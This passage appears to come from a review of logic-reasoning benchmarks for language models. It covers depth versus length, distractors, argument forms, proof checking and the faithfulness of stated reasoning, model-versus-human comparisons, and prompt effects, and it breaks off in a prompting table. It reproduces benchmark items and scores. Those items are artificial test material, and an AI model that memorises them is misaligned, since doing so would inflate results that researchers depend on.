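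The eight models, all released between February and April 2026, were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. All of them scored near 100% on the shallowest items, so they could parse the notation. Most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Later models may stay accurate at greater depths.

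The errors leaned toward "unprovable". Beyond depth 10, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi gave that answer more and more often, and GPT-5.5 did so to a lesser degree. At depth 22, DeepSeek called 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones unprovable. It scored near 50% because it gave the same answer to almost every query.

The Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, often reached their limit of 82,000 output tokens before giving an answer, even at depth 10, where the input was only about 2,500 tokens long. A higher limit might raise their scores. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini used fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, out of a limit of 64,000. The paper suggests that these models use tokens efficiently, but there is another explanation, less favorable to them, that depends on how much work the items require.

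Each predicate in PROLONG has a single rule, so a solver never has to choose between routes. The proofs still branch, because a rule can have several conditions that each need their own proof. Depth counts only the longest path, so the number of rules is much larger than the depth, with a median of 95 at depth 10 and 1,820 at depth 20. To prove a query at depth 20, a solver must establish about 4,255 separate goals, including facts. A model that writes fewer than 20,000 tokens uses fewer than five tokens per goal, so it can't be writing out every goal and must be skipping work or giving up.

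The number of goals also changes how to interpret GPT-5.5's 67%. On a two-answer test, guessing and defaulting to "unprovable" both give an accuracy of (1 + p^d)/2. If depth 20 meant 20 steps, a score of 67% would imply an error at about one step in 19. With 4,255 goals, it implies about one error in 3,900. Even a constant error rate per goal could produce an apparently sudden drop in accuracy. A model that failed on one goal in 1,000 would score 90% at depth 10 and 51% at depth 20, because the number of goals rises from 229 to 4,255.

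### Separating length from depth

In the original benchmark, length and depth have a correlation of 0.97. A regression on the results of four open models attributed nearly all of the fall in accuracy to length and found no significant effect of depth. But regression can't reliably separate the effects of two variables this closely correlated.

The researchers therefore generated 50 new programs with a maximum depth of 10. For each program, they asked one provable and one unprovable query at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, making 600 items in total. All the queries about one program share the same text, so depth can vary while length stays fixed. The table compares the two experiments for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models. The prediction assumes a constant error rate of 0.4% per goal, chosen to match the original result at depth 10.

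| Depth | Goals | Tokens, original | Accuracy, original | Predicted | Accuracy, shared text (about 2,600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 133 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 197 | 99.1% | 98.6% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 21 | 351 | 97.8% | 95.9% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 57 | 690 | 89.5% | 89.7% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 119 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 229 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The shared-text results show that the step-error model is not a complete explanation, even though it comes within four points of the original scores at every depth. A depth-0 query can be answered by checking whether the program contains a particular fact, yet accuracy on these queries fell by almost 14 points when the text became about 20 times longer. With length held fixed, accuracy fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. In the new regression, both effects were significant and similar in size.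 An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58 for length and by 0.70 for depth.

This experiment gives limited evidence about the effect of length, for two reasons. First, the extra text around a shallow query consists of rules and facts that look just like the relevant ones, so a model may have picked the wrong fact because there were more to confuse it with. Second, three of the four models belong to the Qwen family, two of which tended to run out of tokens, so unfinished answers may account for some of the decline.

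### Why JustLogic found almost no length effect

Chen and colleagues tested length while checking whether the word "and" makes items harder. Sentences with "and" are longer, so they made three versions of 350 items, keeping the proof size, query and label the same. The first version was the baseline, the second added premises that didn't affect the answer, and the third used "and" and was as long as the second.

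Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by −1.4 to +3.1 points, with an average of +0.3. The word "and" itself changed accuracy by an average of −1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This doesn't contradict PROLONG, because thousands of extra lines can make a large difference even if a few extra sentences make none. A JustLogic paragraph at size 7 has nine or ten premises on average (perhaps 200 words), and the padding only had to match the length that "and" added. PROLONG's shared-text experiment lengthened a lookup from 133 tokens to about 2,600, and its longest programs have 62,000. However, JustLogic's result does mean that longer paragraphs alone are unlikely to explain its own decline in accuracy with proof size.

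To measure the effect of length, a researcher would keep the proof and query fixed and add either neutral padding or the same number of tokens in premises that share words with the proof. Both versions would need testing at several lengths, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, with a token budget large enough for models to finish. Length would be the cause if both versions lowered accuracy equally, whereas the similar premises would be the cause if only the version containing them did.

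### Width and distractors

QMFOLBench includes a small version of this experiment. Its items have 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors, which reuse predicates from the relevant rules without affecting the answer. For Qwen3-32B, 20 distractors added 603 tokens on average and lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 50.3%. When Zheng and colleagues instead added 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the items without distractors, the model still scored 75.7%. Length therefore accounts for about one of the 26 points lost, at least for this model. But obvious filler is easy to ignore, so irrelevant but well-formed premises might have lowered accuracy more.

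Other models were much less sensitive. Each score in this table comes from 576 items, and the structures without distractors recur in every column.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | −2.6 |
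| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | −21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.3% | −26.4 |

Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode cut its drop in accuracy from 21.5 points to 2.6. Models sometimes got an item right with distractors after getting it wrong without them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra rules can prompt deeper thinking, although a few such changes would happen by chance whenever a model answers two similar versions of an item.

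The benchmark also varies depth and width (the number of conditions and alternatives added to the chain of rules) from 5 to 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed accurate even when depth and width were both 20. Accuracy fell from the smallest combination to the largest by 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. The weaker models' scores also declined overall, but they rose and fell between neighboring combinations.

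Those two losses can't be attributed to depth, because width quadrupled at the same time. Comparing depths 5 and 20 at a single width would isolate the effect of depth, and comparing widths 5 and 20 at a single depth would isolate the effect of width. With 180 items per combination, a score near 90% has a margin of error of more than four points, so a single comparison would detect only large effects. Averaging over all four widths would give 720 items at each depth and a smaller margin of error.

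Even without that analysis, the results show that models can fail for different reasons. Qwen3.5-27B lost about as much accuracy from 20 distractors as from the larger proofs, while DeepSeek in thinking mode lost five times as much from the larger proofs as from the distractors. A benchmark that increased distractors and proof size together would have shown similar accuracy curves for the two models.

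Depth 20 is also a much smaller task in QMFOLBench than in PROLONG. In QMFOLBench it involves 20 rules, apart from distractors, and the largest items average about 1,380 tokens. In PROLONG it involves about 1,820 rules and 46,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on QMFOLBench are therefore compatible with GPT-5.5's 67% on PROLONG.

### The kind of inference

The step-error model treats every step as equally hard, but some argument forms cause more mistakes than others. Chen and colleagues compared JustLogic items of the same proof size with and without each form, and averaged the differences over models:

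| Argument form in the proof | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constructive dilemma | +6.1 points |
| Modus ponens | +5.7 points |
| Modus tollens | −8.0 points |
| Reductio ad absurdum | −10.4 points |

The forms that were easiest in one-step items also tended to have the most positive effects in longer proofs. This held for all nine models with enough data, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. The one-step scores are rough because they include only one constructive dilemma and two to five hypothetical syllogisms per model.

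The effects on deduction may be larger than the table shows. An Uncertain query is usually unrelated to the proof in its paragraph, so the forms in that proof should hardly affect accuracy on the query. If they have no effect at all, reductio ad absurdum lowers accuracy on the True and False items by about 16 points.

Hard forms also contribute to the decline with size. Reductio ad absurdum makes up about 18% of the forms in JustLogic. Roughly one proof in five contains it at size 1, compared with about three in four at size 7, because larger proofs have more chances to draw it. The mix of forms also changes with size. Hypothetical syllogisms appear in only about 3% or 4% of the one-step test items but make up almost 8% of forms in the whole dataset, because larger proofs have more conditionals to support. The model would be better if it gave each form its own p and multiplied them. With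 invented values of 0.98 for modus ponens and 0.85 for reductio ad absurdum, a proof with four uses of modus ponens would succeed 92% of the time, and a proof with two of each 69% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the easier forms may be the ones people use more often. Negation may also explain the difference, because modus tollens and reductio ad absurdum both rely on it, and JustLogic expresses it in awkward phrases such as "does not correspond with reality". To prove a plain statement by reductio, the generator has to start from the statement's negation, which adds another "not". The comparison doesn't show whether models have trouble with the inference or with the wording.

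Rewriting a single premise would help to separate them. Both of these arguments prove that the bridge is not open:

- Modus tollens: If the bridge is open, the road is busy. The road is not busy.
- Modus ponens: If the road is not busy, the bridge is not open. The road is not busy.

The two conditionals are logically equivalent, and everything else is the same. The modus ponens version contains more negation, so if models still do better on it, negation can't explain the difference. A researcher could make this swap at one step of a seven-step proof and leave the other six unchanged.

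### Total steps and steps in sequence

A proof of size 7 can be a single chain of seven steps or several shorter branches. The chain should be harder if accuracy depends on how long a model has to carry one result forward, but the shape shouldn't matter if accuracy depends only on the total number of steps.

Chen and colleagues looked in their existing results for a difference between the effects of chain length and proof size, and couldn't find one. After correction, none of 42 comparisons between chain lengths at a fixed proof size was significant, and only one of 36 comparisons between proof sizes at a fixed chain length was significant. The graphs of accuracy against the two measures also look alike, with GPT-5.5's accuracy staying close to flat and o1-mini's falling steeply in both.

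This is weak evidence that shape doesn't matter, because the 150 test items at each size are spread over several chain lengths. With two groups of 50 and accuracies around 70%, a difference would have to be about 30 percentage points to pass the strictest threshold for 42 comparisons. Real seven-step chains are so rare that the test set should contain only about three.

A generator could settle the question by producing two groups of items. One group would have seven forms in a single chain, and the other would have the same seven forms arranged so that the longest chain is three. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at around 70% accuracy would require about 1,300 items in each group, though matched pairs could reduce that number. The premises in both groups would need the same total length and the same mix of forms. Otherwise, differences in length or form could explain a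 gap in accuracy.

### Search, and steps that models don't write down

A long proof may also be hard because the model has to search for it. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct next step. Suppose the dog barks and the cat hides if the alarm rings, the baby wakes if the dog barks, and the vase falls if the cat hides. To prove that the baby wakes if the alarm rings, a reader has to look two steps ahead to see that the dog barking is the right first step, so the lookahead is 2. With only one path, the lookahead would be 1 however long the path was.

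The DeepRD dataset has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start. It also includes unbranched chains of up to 1,536 steps as a control, since they require no search. The accuracy of the reasoning models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, dropped abruptly once lookahead was large enough. These two models had scored 96% and 99% on an older graph benchmark, but its hardest problems have an average lookahead below 2. The models also failed on long enough chains, so search can't be the only cause. Comparing a chain with a branched problem that has the same path length and amount of text isolates the effect of search.

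How far ahead a model can look depends partly on its training. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained small models to name the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning first. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookahead up to 256 when the training problems got harder in stages. It stalled at about 45% when it trained on the full range of difficulty from the start with the same amount of compute.

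The gains slowed as training went on. A curve with a ceiling fitted the results better than one that kept rising, and the estimated ceiling for this model was a lookahead of about 324. For three models from another family, Pythia, the estimated ceiling rose with model size, from 51 to 82 to 235. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that model size and training both affect the limit. Some of the skill carried over to other tests. A slightly larger Qwen model scored 53.5% on JustLogic after training in stages and 46.1% after training without stages.

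A model that answers without writing has to fit all its reasoning into a fixed number of layers, the network's successive stages of computation. Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small transformers to decide whether five "if" statements link one letter to another. A two-layer network learned this when its training examples spelled out the chain, because it could write one link and then use it to find the next. Without those written steps, their models failed to learn the task unless the data contained a bias they could exploit.

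This may help explain why models with reasoning switched off do so much worse on QMFOLBench. It also suggests testing any decline with depth by giving the same model the same items with different limits on how much it can write. If accuracy at depth 20 rises with the limit, the model needed to write more. If accuracy stays flat while the model leaves most of the allowed length unused, as several models did on PROLONG, a larger limit won't help.

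## Checking the reasoning behind a correct answer

A model can choose the right label out of three without finding a proof. If it guesses uniformly whenever it can't work out the answer, then the fraction of its correct answers that it worked out is its chance-corrected score divided by its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Correct answers that the model worked out |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
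| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 94% |

These figures are optimistic, since shortcuts can also produce correct answers without a proof. To check the reasoning, a researcher can ask for a proof and grade it, read the model's reasoning, or change the premises and see whether the answer changes.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Tafjord and colleagues graded proofs as well as answers when they introduced ProofWriter. They trained one version to output an answer and a complete proof all at once. The other version writes a single new conclusion with a one-step proof, adds that conclusion to the premises, and repeats until it finds nothing new. A program then assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

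Both versions were trained on problems up to depth 3. The table shows their results on the open-world test, including two depths absent from the training data.

| Depth | All at once, answers | All at once, proofs | Step by step, answers | Step by step, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 98.8% | 86.4% |

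At depth 5, at most 37% of the all-at-once version's correct answers came with a correct proof. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that it handled five steps almost as well as three.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of generating longer proofs. Proofs get longer with depth, while the label is always one word, and this version had not been trained on proofs deeper than three steps. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on problems up to depth 5, its proof accuracy at that depth rose to 91.4%.

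They also checked whether the all-at-once version agreed with its own proofs. They split each proof into steps and asked the model whether each conclusion followed from the sentences cited for it. For the model trained to depth 3, 35.1% of the depth-5 questions had a correct proof, but only 16.4% had a correct proof that also passed this check. This is probably because a proof can cite the right sentences in the right order but state a wrong intermediate conclusion.

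The grading itself was strict. A proof scored full marks if it exactly matched a stored proof and zero otherwise, so one wrong citation cost as much as complete nonsense. Exact matching can also reject valid proofs. Take these premises:

- The oven is hot.
- If the oven is hot, the kitchen is warm.
- If the kitchen is warm, the bread is ready.
- If the oven is hot, the bread is ready.

The first and last premises prove in one step that the bread is ready, and the first three prove it in two. If the dataset stores only the two-step proof, the grader will mark the one-step proof wrong.

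ProofWriter mostly avoids marking valid proofs wrong because its dataset stores every possible proof, more than 3,000 for some questions. This is feasible only because its items use few names and attributes and its rules run in one direction. JustLogic stores one proof per item, although its seven argument forms often allow others. Requiring an exact match there would reject valid alternatives, so a grader should instead check whether each step is valid.

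### Proofs that a program can check

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in propositional logic and simple equations. Models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts of them or fill in missing steps. Most of the proofs are in a small formal language called NDL, whose rules fit in the prompt. A program checks that every step uses only premises, current assumptions or earlier conclusions, and that the stated rule gives the stated result. It accepts any valid proof of the conclusion.

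The basic writing task has 400 problems, typically with only three sentence letters. The conclusion follows from the premises in every problem, so a model asked only for a label could score 100% by always answering True.

The paper gives each of 24 models two scores, one from a strict checker and one from a tolerant checker. The strict checker rejects a proof for any error. The tolerant one repairs missing brackets and ignores double negations and similar slips, but still rejects a step whose conclusion doesn't follow. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof followed a sound plan but grouped "p and q and r" incorrectly in NDL. It treated "p and q" as the first part, while the prompt specified p alone, so the strict checker rejected the whole proof.

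| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The tolerant checker raised scores by 19 points on average, but it helped GPT-4o little because GPT-4o seldom found a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 33 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on one measure and five points on the other, so a figure for proof accuracy means little unless the researcher describes the checker.

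Some failures were errors of logic. In one problem, GPT-5 had to derive A from "not C, or A" and other premises. It considered the two cases separately, and in the case where C is false it asserted A without deriving it. A does follow from the premises, so the label True would have been correct, but GPT-5's argument doesn't prove A.

An invalid step doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. The paper found that models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when given it by itself.

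Another task gave models 300 finished proofs, half of them correct. The table compares their accuracy at judging whether a proof was correct with their accuracy when they also had to identify the first error in a faulty proof.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

Guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right, so GPT-4o's 51% shows no ability to check proofs. The stronger models' scores drop much less when they have to explain their verdicts. An explanation can also be right when the verdict is wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but ended its description of the supposed error by concluding that the proof was correct.

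As proofs grew to about 50 lines, accuracy on this checking task fell only slightly for the ten best models and somewhat more for the others. This is weak evidence against errors accumulating over the lines of a proof. If a model had a 0.2% chance of error on each line, its accuracy would fall from 98% at 10 lines to 90% at 50, and a comparison with about 30 proofs in each length group could easily miss that drop. On a harder version, with proofs hundreds of lines long and more assumptions nested inside one another, even the strongest models struggled.

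The effect of length is harder to measure when models write the proofs, because a model that solves only easy problems will produce mostly short ones. The leading models' proofs were about equally long on problems they had all solved, and the paper concludes that length is uninformative for the basic writing task. The shortest correct proof found for each problem had a median length of 19 lines, so the task contains few long proofs. The paper also reports that writing is generally more sensitive than checking to the size of the problem. This makes sense because checking a proof doesn't require searching for one.

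### Reading a model's reasoning

Models usually reason in ordinary prose, which programs can't check reliably, so a person or another model has to read it. In PROLONG, each unprovable query fails because of a single altered fact that is already known, which makes the reasoning easier to check. A model that has followed the rules should be able to name the missing fact.

At depth 22, where most models are close to chance, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" to 84 of the 100 unprovable queries. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* sorts those 84 answers by the reason the model gave:

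| Reason given | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Another fact, which the program could prove | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| None | 14 |

The paper concludes that the reasoning is not faithful to the actual derivation. In 21 answers, the model attributed the gap to a fact that could be proved, so its stated reason is wrong. The 29 vague or missing explanations do not show whether the model found the gap, so the share of correct answers with the right reason could be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

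The 34 successes are fairly strong evidence of reasoning, since a typical program at this depth has more than 6,000 facts and a lucky guess is very unlikely. But a model might find the altered fact without using the rules. The unprovable query's facts are a copy of the provable query's with one fact changed, so the model could compare the two sets and find the mismatch.

The evidence is also limited because OpenAI provides only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which can leave out a fact that the model did find. GPT-5.5 also did the first grading, and a model may repeat its own mistakes when it grades its own work. The researchers checked 10% of the problems by hand.

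DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning is available, and its results are worse. It called almost every query at this depth unprovable, and it named the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. When it wrongly called a provable query unprovable, its reasoning usually included the false claim that some condition had no support in the program.

Chen and colleagues read models' reasoning on JustLogic to find out why they gave wrong answers. They describe four kinds of error:

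- The model contradicts something it established earlier.
- It chooses a suitable argument form but draws the wrong conclusion from it.
- It chooses an argument form that doesn't fit the premises.
- It misreads a sentence.

For example, one premise was "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly", which uses one of JustLogic's phrasings for "not". GPT-4o objected that the sentence reported only a mistaken belief, not whether the claim was true. It overlooked that a mistaken belief is false.

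Chen and colleagues don't count how often each error occurred, though they describe misreadings as about as common as the others. They looked only at wrong answers, so their list can't show how often the same errors occur in the reasoning behind correct ones. A model that misreads a "not" and answers Uncertain will still be right if the correct answer is Uncertain. Grading the reasoning in a random sample of correct answers from each class would show how often this happens.

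### Changing the premises

A researcher can also test what an answer depends on without reading the model's written reasoning, as in the sentence-deletion test on RuleTaker mentioned earlier.

Clark and colleagues started with 5,904 questions whose statements had a proof and whose premises contained no "not". They created 113,978 altered questions by deleting one sentence from the premises each time. In 20,746 of these, every proof needed the deleted sentence. The model switched to False in 81% of those cases but almost never when the deleted sentence was irrelevant, so a general tendency to answer False can't explain the switches.

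In the remaining 19% of cases, the model still answered True even though removing the sentence had broken the proof. Its original, correct answer did not depend on that sentence in the way a proof would. These failures were concentrated in certain questions. The model identified exactly the needed sentences for more than 70% of questions. Questions had 3.5 needed sentences on average, so if the failures had been spread evenly, the model would have responded correctly to every removal for only about half of them.

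With three labels, removing a premise can turn True into Uncertain but never into False, because restoring the premise couldn't undo a disproof. To get a False item, the researcher has to replace a premise instead. Here is a group of four related items, all with the query "The float rises":

| Version | Premises | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The pump is on. If the pump is on, the tank fills. If the tank fills, the float rises. The lamp is red. | True |
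| Irrelevant premise removed | The same, without "The lamp is red" | True |
| Needed premise removed | The same as the original, without "If the pump is on, the tank fills" | Uncertain |
| Premise replaced | The same as the original, but with "If the tank fills, the float does not rise" as the third premise | False |

If the four versions of a problem are scored separately, a model that always answers True scores 50%. If a model must get all four right to earn a point, it scores zero, as does any model that gives the same answer regardless of the changes. A model that guesses uniformly among True, False and Uncertain would get all four right in about one group in 81.

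Removing "If the tank fills, the float rises" would also make the query Uncertain, but the query's statement would then be missing from the premises, and a model could get the answer by matching text. Removing a premise from the middle of the proof avoids this, but it can leave another clue because a statement inside a proof usually appears in two premises and now appears in only one. Irrelevant sentences, such as the one about the lamp, help hide this clue because their statements also appear only once.

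Under group scoring, a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all four right only 81% of the time, so a researcher should also report accuracy on individual items. Group scoring also requires more items, because 150 items at one depth make only 37 complete groups.

### Whether the label is enough

One could reply that the task asks only for a label. A truth table determines whether premises entail a query without using any argument forms, and its answers are not lucky guesses. A model might also reach the right label by considering cases but fail to write a good proof. The difference between the strict and tolerant scores on ProofGrid shows how much the requirements of a formal language can lower a score.

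Checking only the final answers is reasonable if someone just needs correct labels for more items from the same generator. It is less reasonable when researchers treat accuracy as evidence of deduction, because a model that relies on a shortcut will start to fail on items without that shortcut.

Written reasoning also may not match the computation that produced the answer. ProofWriter's all-at-once version wrote its answer before its proof, so the proof could not have helped it choose the answer. Whether the proof is correct or faulty, it doesn't show whether such a system deduced its answer or guessed. The same problem applies to PROLONG's traces, especially where only a summary is available.

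Asking a model about intermediate conclusions doesn't show how it reached its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* discusses LogicNLI, a benchmark whose creators tested whether models that accepted a conclusion also accepted the earlier steps of its stored proof. The paper points out that this test measures consistency, since a model can accept every step without having used any of them.

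ProofWriter's step-by-step version partly solves the problem by having a program read the answer off the conclusions the model has written. The model never gives a separate answer that could come from somewhere else, so Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs faithful by definition. The proofs still don't show how the network arrives at each step, and the method is slow because it derives everything it can before looking for the query among its conclusions.

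Tests that change the premises avoid the objection because they compare only answers. They give better evidence of whether a label depends on the premises that justify it, but passing them doesn't show that every intermediate step was valid. Proof grading measures whether a model can produce an argument that others can check, which is useful when someone has to decide whether to trust the conclusion.

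## Comparing models with one another and with people

GPT-5.5 has the highest score in the latest JustLogic results, at 88.8%, while 18 crowdworkers averaged 73.0%. Chen and colleagues published these figures in November 2026, but the newest model, GPT-5.5, dates from April 23, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Model date | Items | Accuracy | Interval |
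|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1,050 | 88.8% | 86.7–90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1,050 | 82.0% | 79.6–84.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 350 | 80.9% | 76.4–84.6% |
| People | – | 42 | 73.0% | 64.7–80.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 70 | 72.9% | 61.5–81.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 62.7–68.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 2024 | 1,050 | 64.6% | 61.6–67.4% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 2024 | 350 | 62.0% | 56.8–66.9% |
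| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 2025 | 350 | 61.7% | 56.5–66.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 1,050 | 57.8% | 54.8–60.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 1,050 | 51.8% | 48.8–54.8% |

Because access to some models was limited, o1 answered only 70 items and three other models answered only 350. Chen and colleagues gave each model the first 10, 50 or 150 items at each proof size, so the larger sets include the smaller ones. They can therefore rescore every model on the 70 items that o1 answered.

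On those 70 items, GPT-5.5 scores 87.1%, DeepSeek R1 85.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.4% and o1 72.9%. DeepSeek R1 is now ahead of Gemini and only one item behind GPT-5.5. But it got only about 80% of its other 280 items right, so the shared items happened to be easier for it. A ranking that mixes scores from different sets of items can't separate this kind of luck from ability.

### Counting the items on which two models differ

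A fairer comparison uses only items that both models answered. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't help decide which model is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that got such an item right.

*Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, has a clear example with newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of its 80 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. GPT solved 12 that Claude didn't, and Claude solved two that GPT didn't. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 coin tosses is

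2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013

where 1, 14 and 91 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads. A ten-problem lead is good evidence here because the models disagreed on so few problems. If the split had been 25 to 15, the lead would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.15.

After Holm's correction, Chen and colleagues find that 35 of 55 pairs of models differ significantly when each pair is compared on its largest shared set, but only 15 of 55 do on the common 70 items. (Their tables list ten models, which make 45 pairs. Eleven would make 55, so the count seems to include an entry that the tables leave out.)

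The drop from 35 to 15 comes mostly from the small sample. GPT-5.5 beat o1 by 61 to 51 on the 70 items, but a difference of that size couldn't have been significant after correction. With 15 pairs already accepted, Holm's method compares the next p-value with 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved every item that o1 solved and ten more, the p-value would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. A lead of 14 percentage points was too small for this comparison to detect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the two models are equally good.

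The larger sets support firmer conclusions. GPT-5.5 ranks first, significantly ahead of both Gemini 2.5 Flash (on 1,050 items) and DeepSeek R1 (on 350). Gemini and DeepSeek R1 come next and don't differ significantly from each other. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B also don't differ significantly from each other.

### What the human average means

Chen and colleagues recruited 18 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $24 an hour. The participants differed in education and in how well they knew propositional logic. Each person answered one of six fixed sets of seven questions, one at each proof size, and three people answered each set. The study therefore has 126 answers to 42 different questions. A separate question checked whether participants understood the task, and a wrong answer to it voided that person's other answers.

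They got 92 of the 126 answers right:

| Correct answers out of seven | People |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 |

Seven questions are too few to show that these people range from poor reasoners to perfect ones. If all 18 had the same 73% chance of getting any question right, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The observed standard deviation is 19.5 points, so most of the spread could be luck.

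The same problem affects the four perfect scores. Chen and colleagues wrote in their May 2025 abstract that the best reasoning models were "significantly worse than the human ceiling". In the 2026 revision, they dropped this claim and called 100% the highest accuracy observed. The new wording is better, because the Wilson interval for seven correct answers out of seven is 64.6% to 100%. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy would also get a perfect score on about 44% of random seven-question sets. Comparing the best of 18 short human tests with one long model test favors the people.

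Chen and colleagues compared models with people on the same 42 items using a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, only DeepSeek R1 was significantly above the human average (p = 0.014). The p-value for GPT-5.5 was slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.070), and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash was well above it (p = 0.343).

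GPT-5.5 clearly beat DeepSeek R1 on 350 items, so these results don't show that DeepSeek R1 reasons better. GPT-5.5 may also reason better than the participants, despite these results. I would put more weight on its much larger test, where it scored 16 points above them, although the participants answered different items.

A model that scores "above the human average" labeled a larger share of these items correctly than this group of 18 crowdworkers did on average. This doesn't show that the model reasons better than most people, or than people who have studied logic. Four of the crowdworkers scored higher than GPT-5.5's 88.8%, although each answered only seven questions. A group of logic students would probably have had a different average.

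People also showed no decline on larger proofs, scoring 77.8% at size 1 and 83.3% at size 7. But there were only 18 answers at each size, and the confidence interval for the size 1 score runs from about 55% to 91%, so a considerable decline could have gone undetected. People did better on items that the shortcut rule gets wrong than they did overall, which suggests they weren't using the shortcut.

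### How much the prompt changes the score

A model's place in the ranking also depends on how researchers ask the question. Chen and colleagues tried six prompting methods on the four models from 2024 that had no special training in reasoning:

- **Zero-shot:** instructions without examples.
- **Few-shot:** three worked examples.
- **Chain of thought:** three examples that include the reasoning.
- **Self-consistency:** five chain-of-thought answers, decided by majority vote.
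- **Tree of thought:** the model proposes three possible next steps, picks one, and repeats.
- **No logic terms:** a chain-of-thought prompt that doesn't mention propositional logic.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.8% | 53.1% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Few-shot | 41.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 57.8% | 64.6% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
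| Self-consistency | 54.6% | 58.6% | 50.3% | 67.1% |
| Tree of thought | 38.6% | 60.6% | 48.6% | 71.4% |
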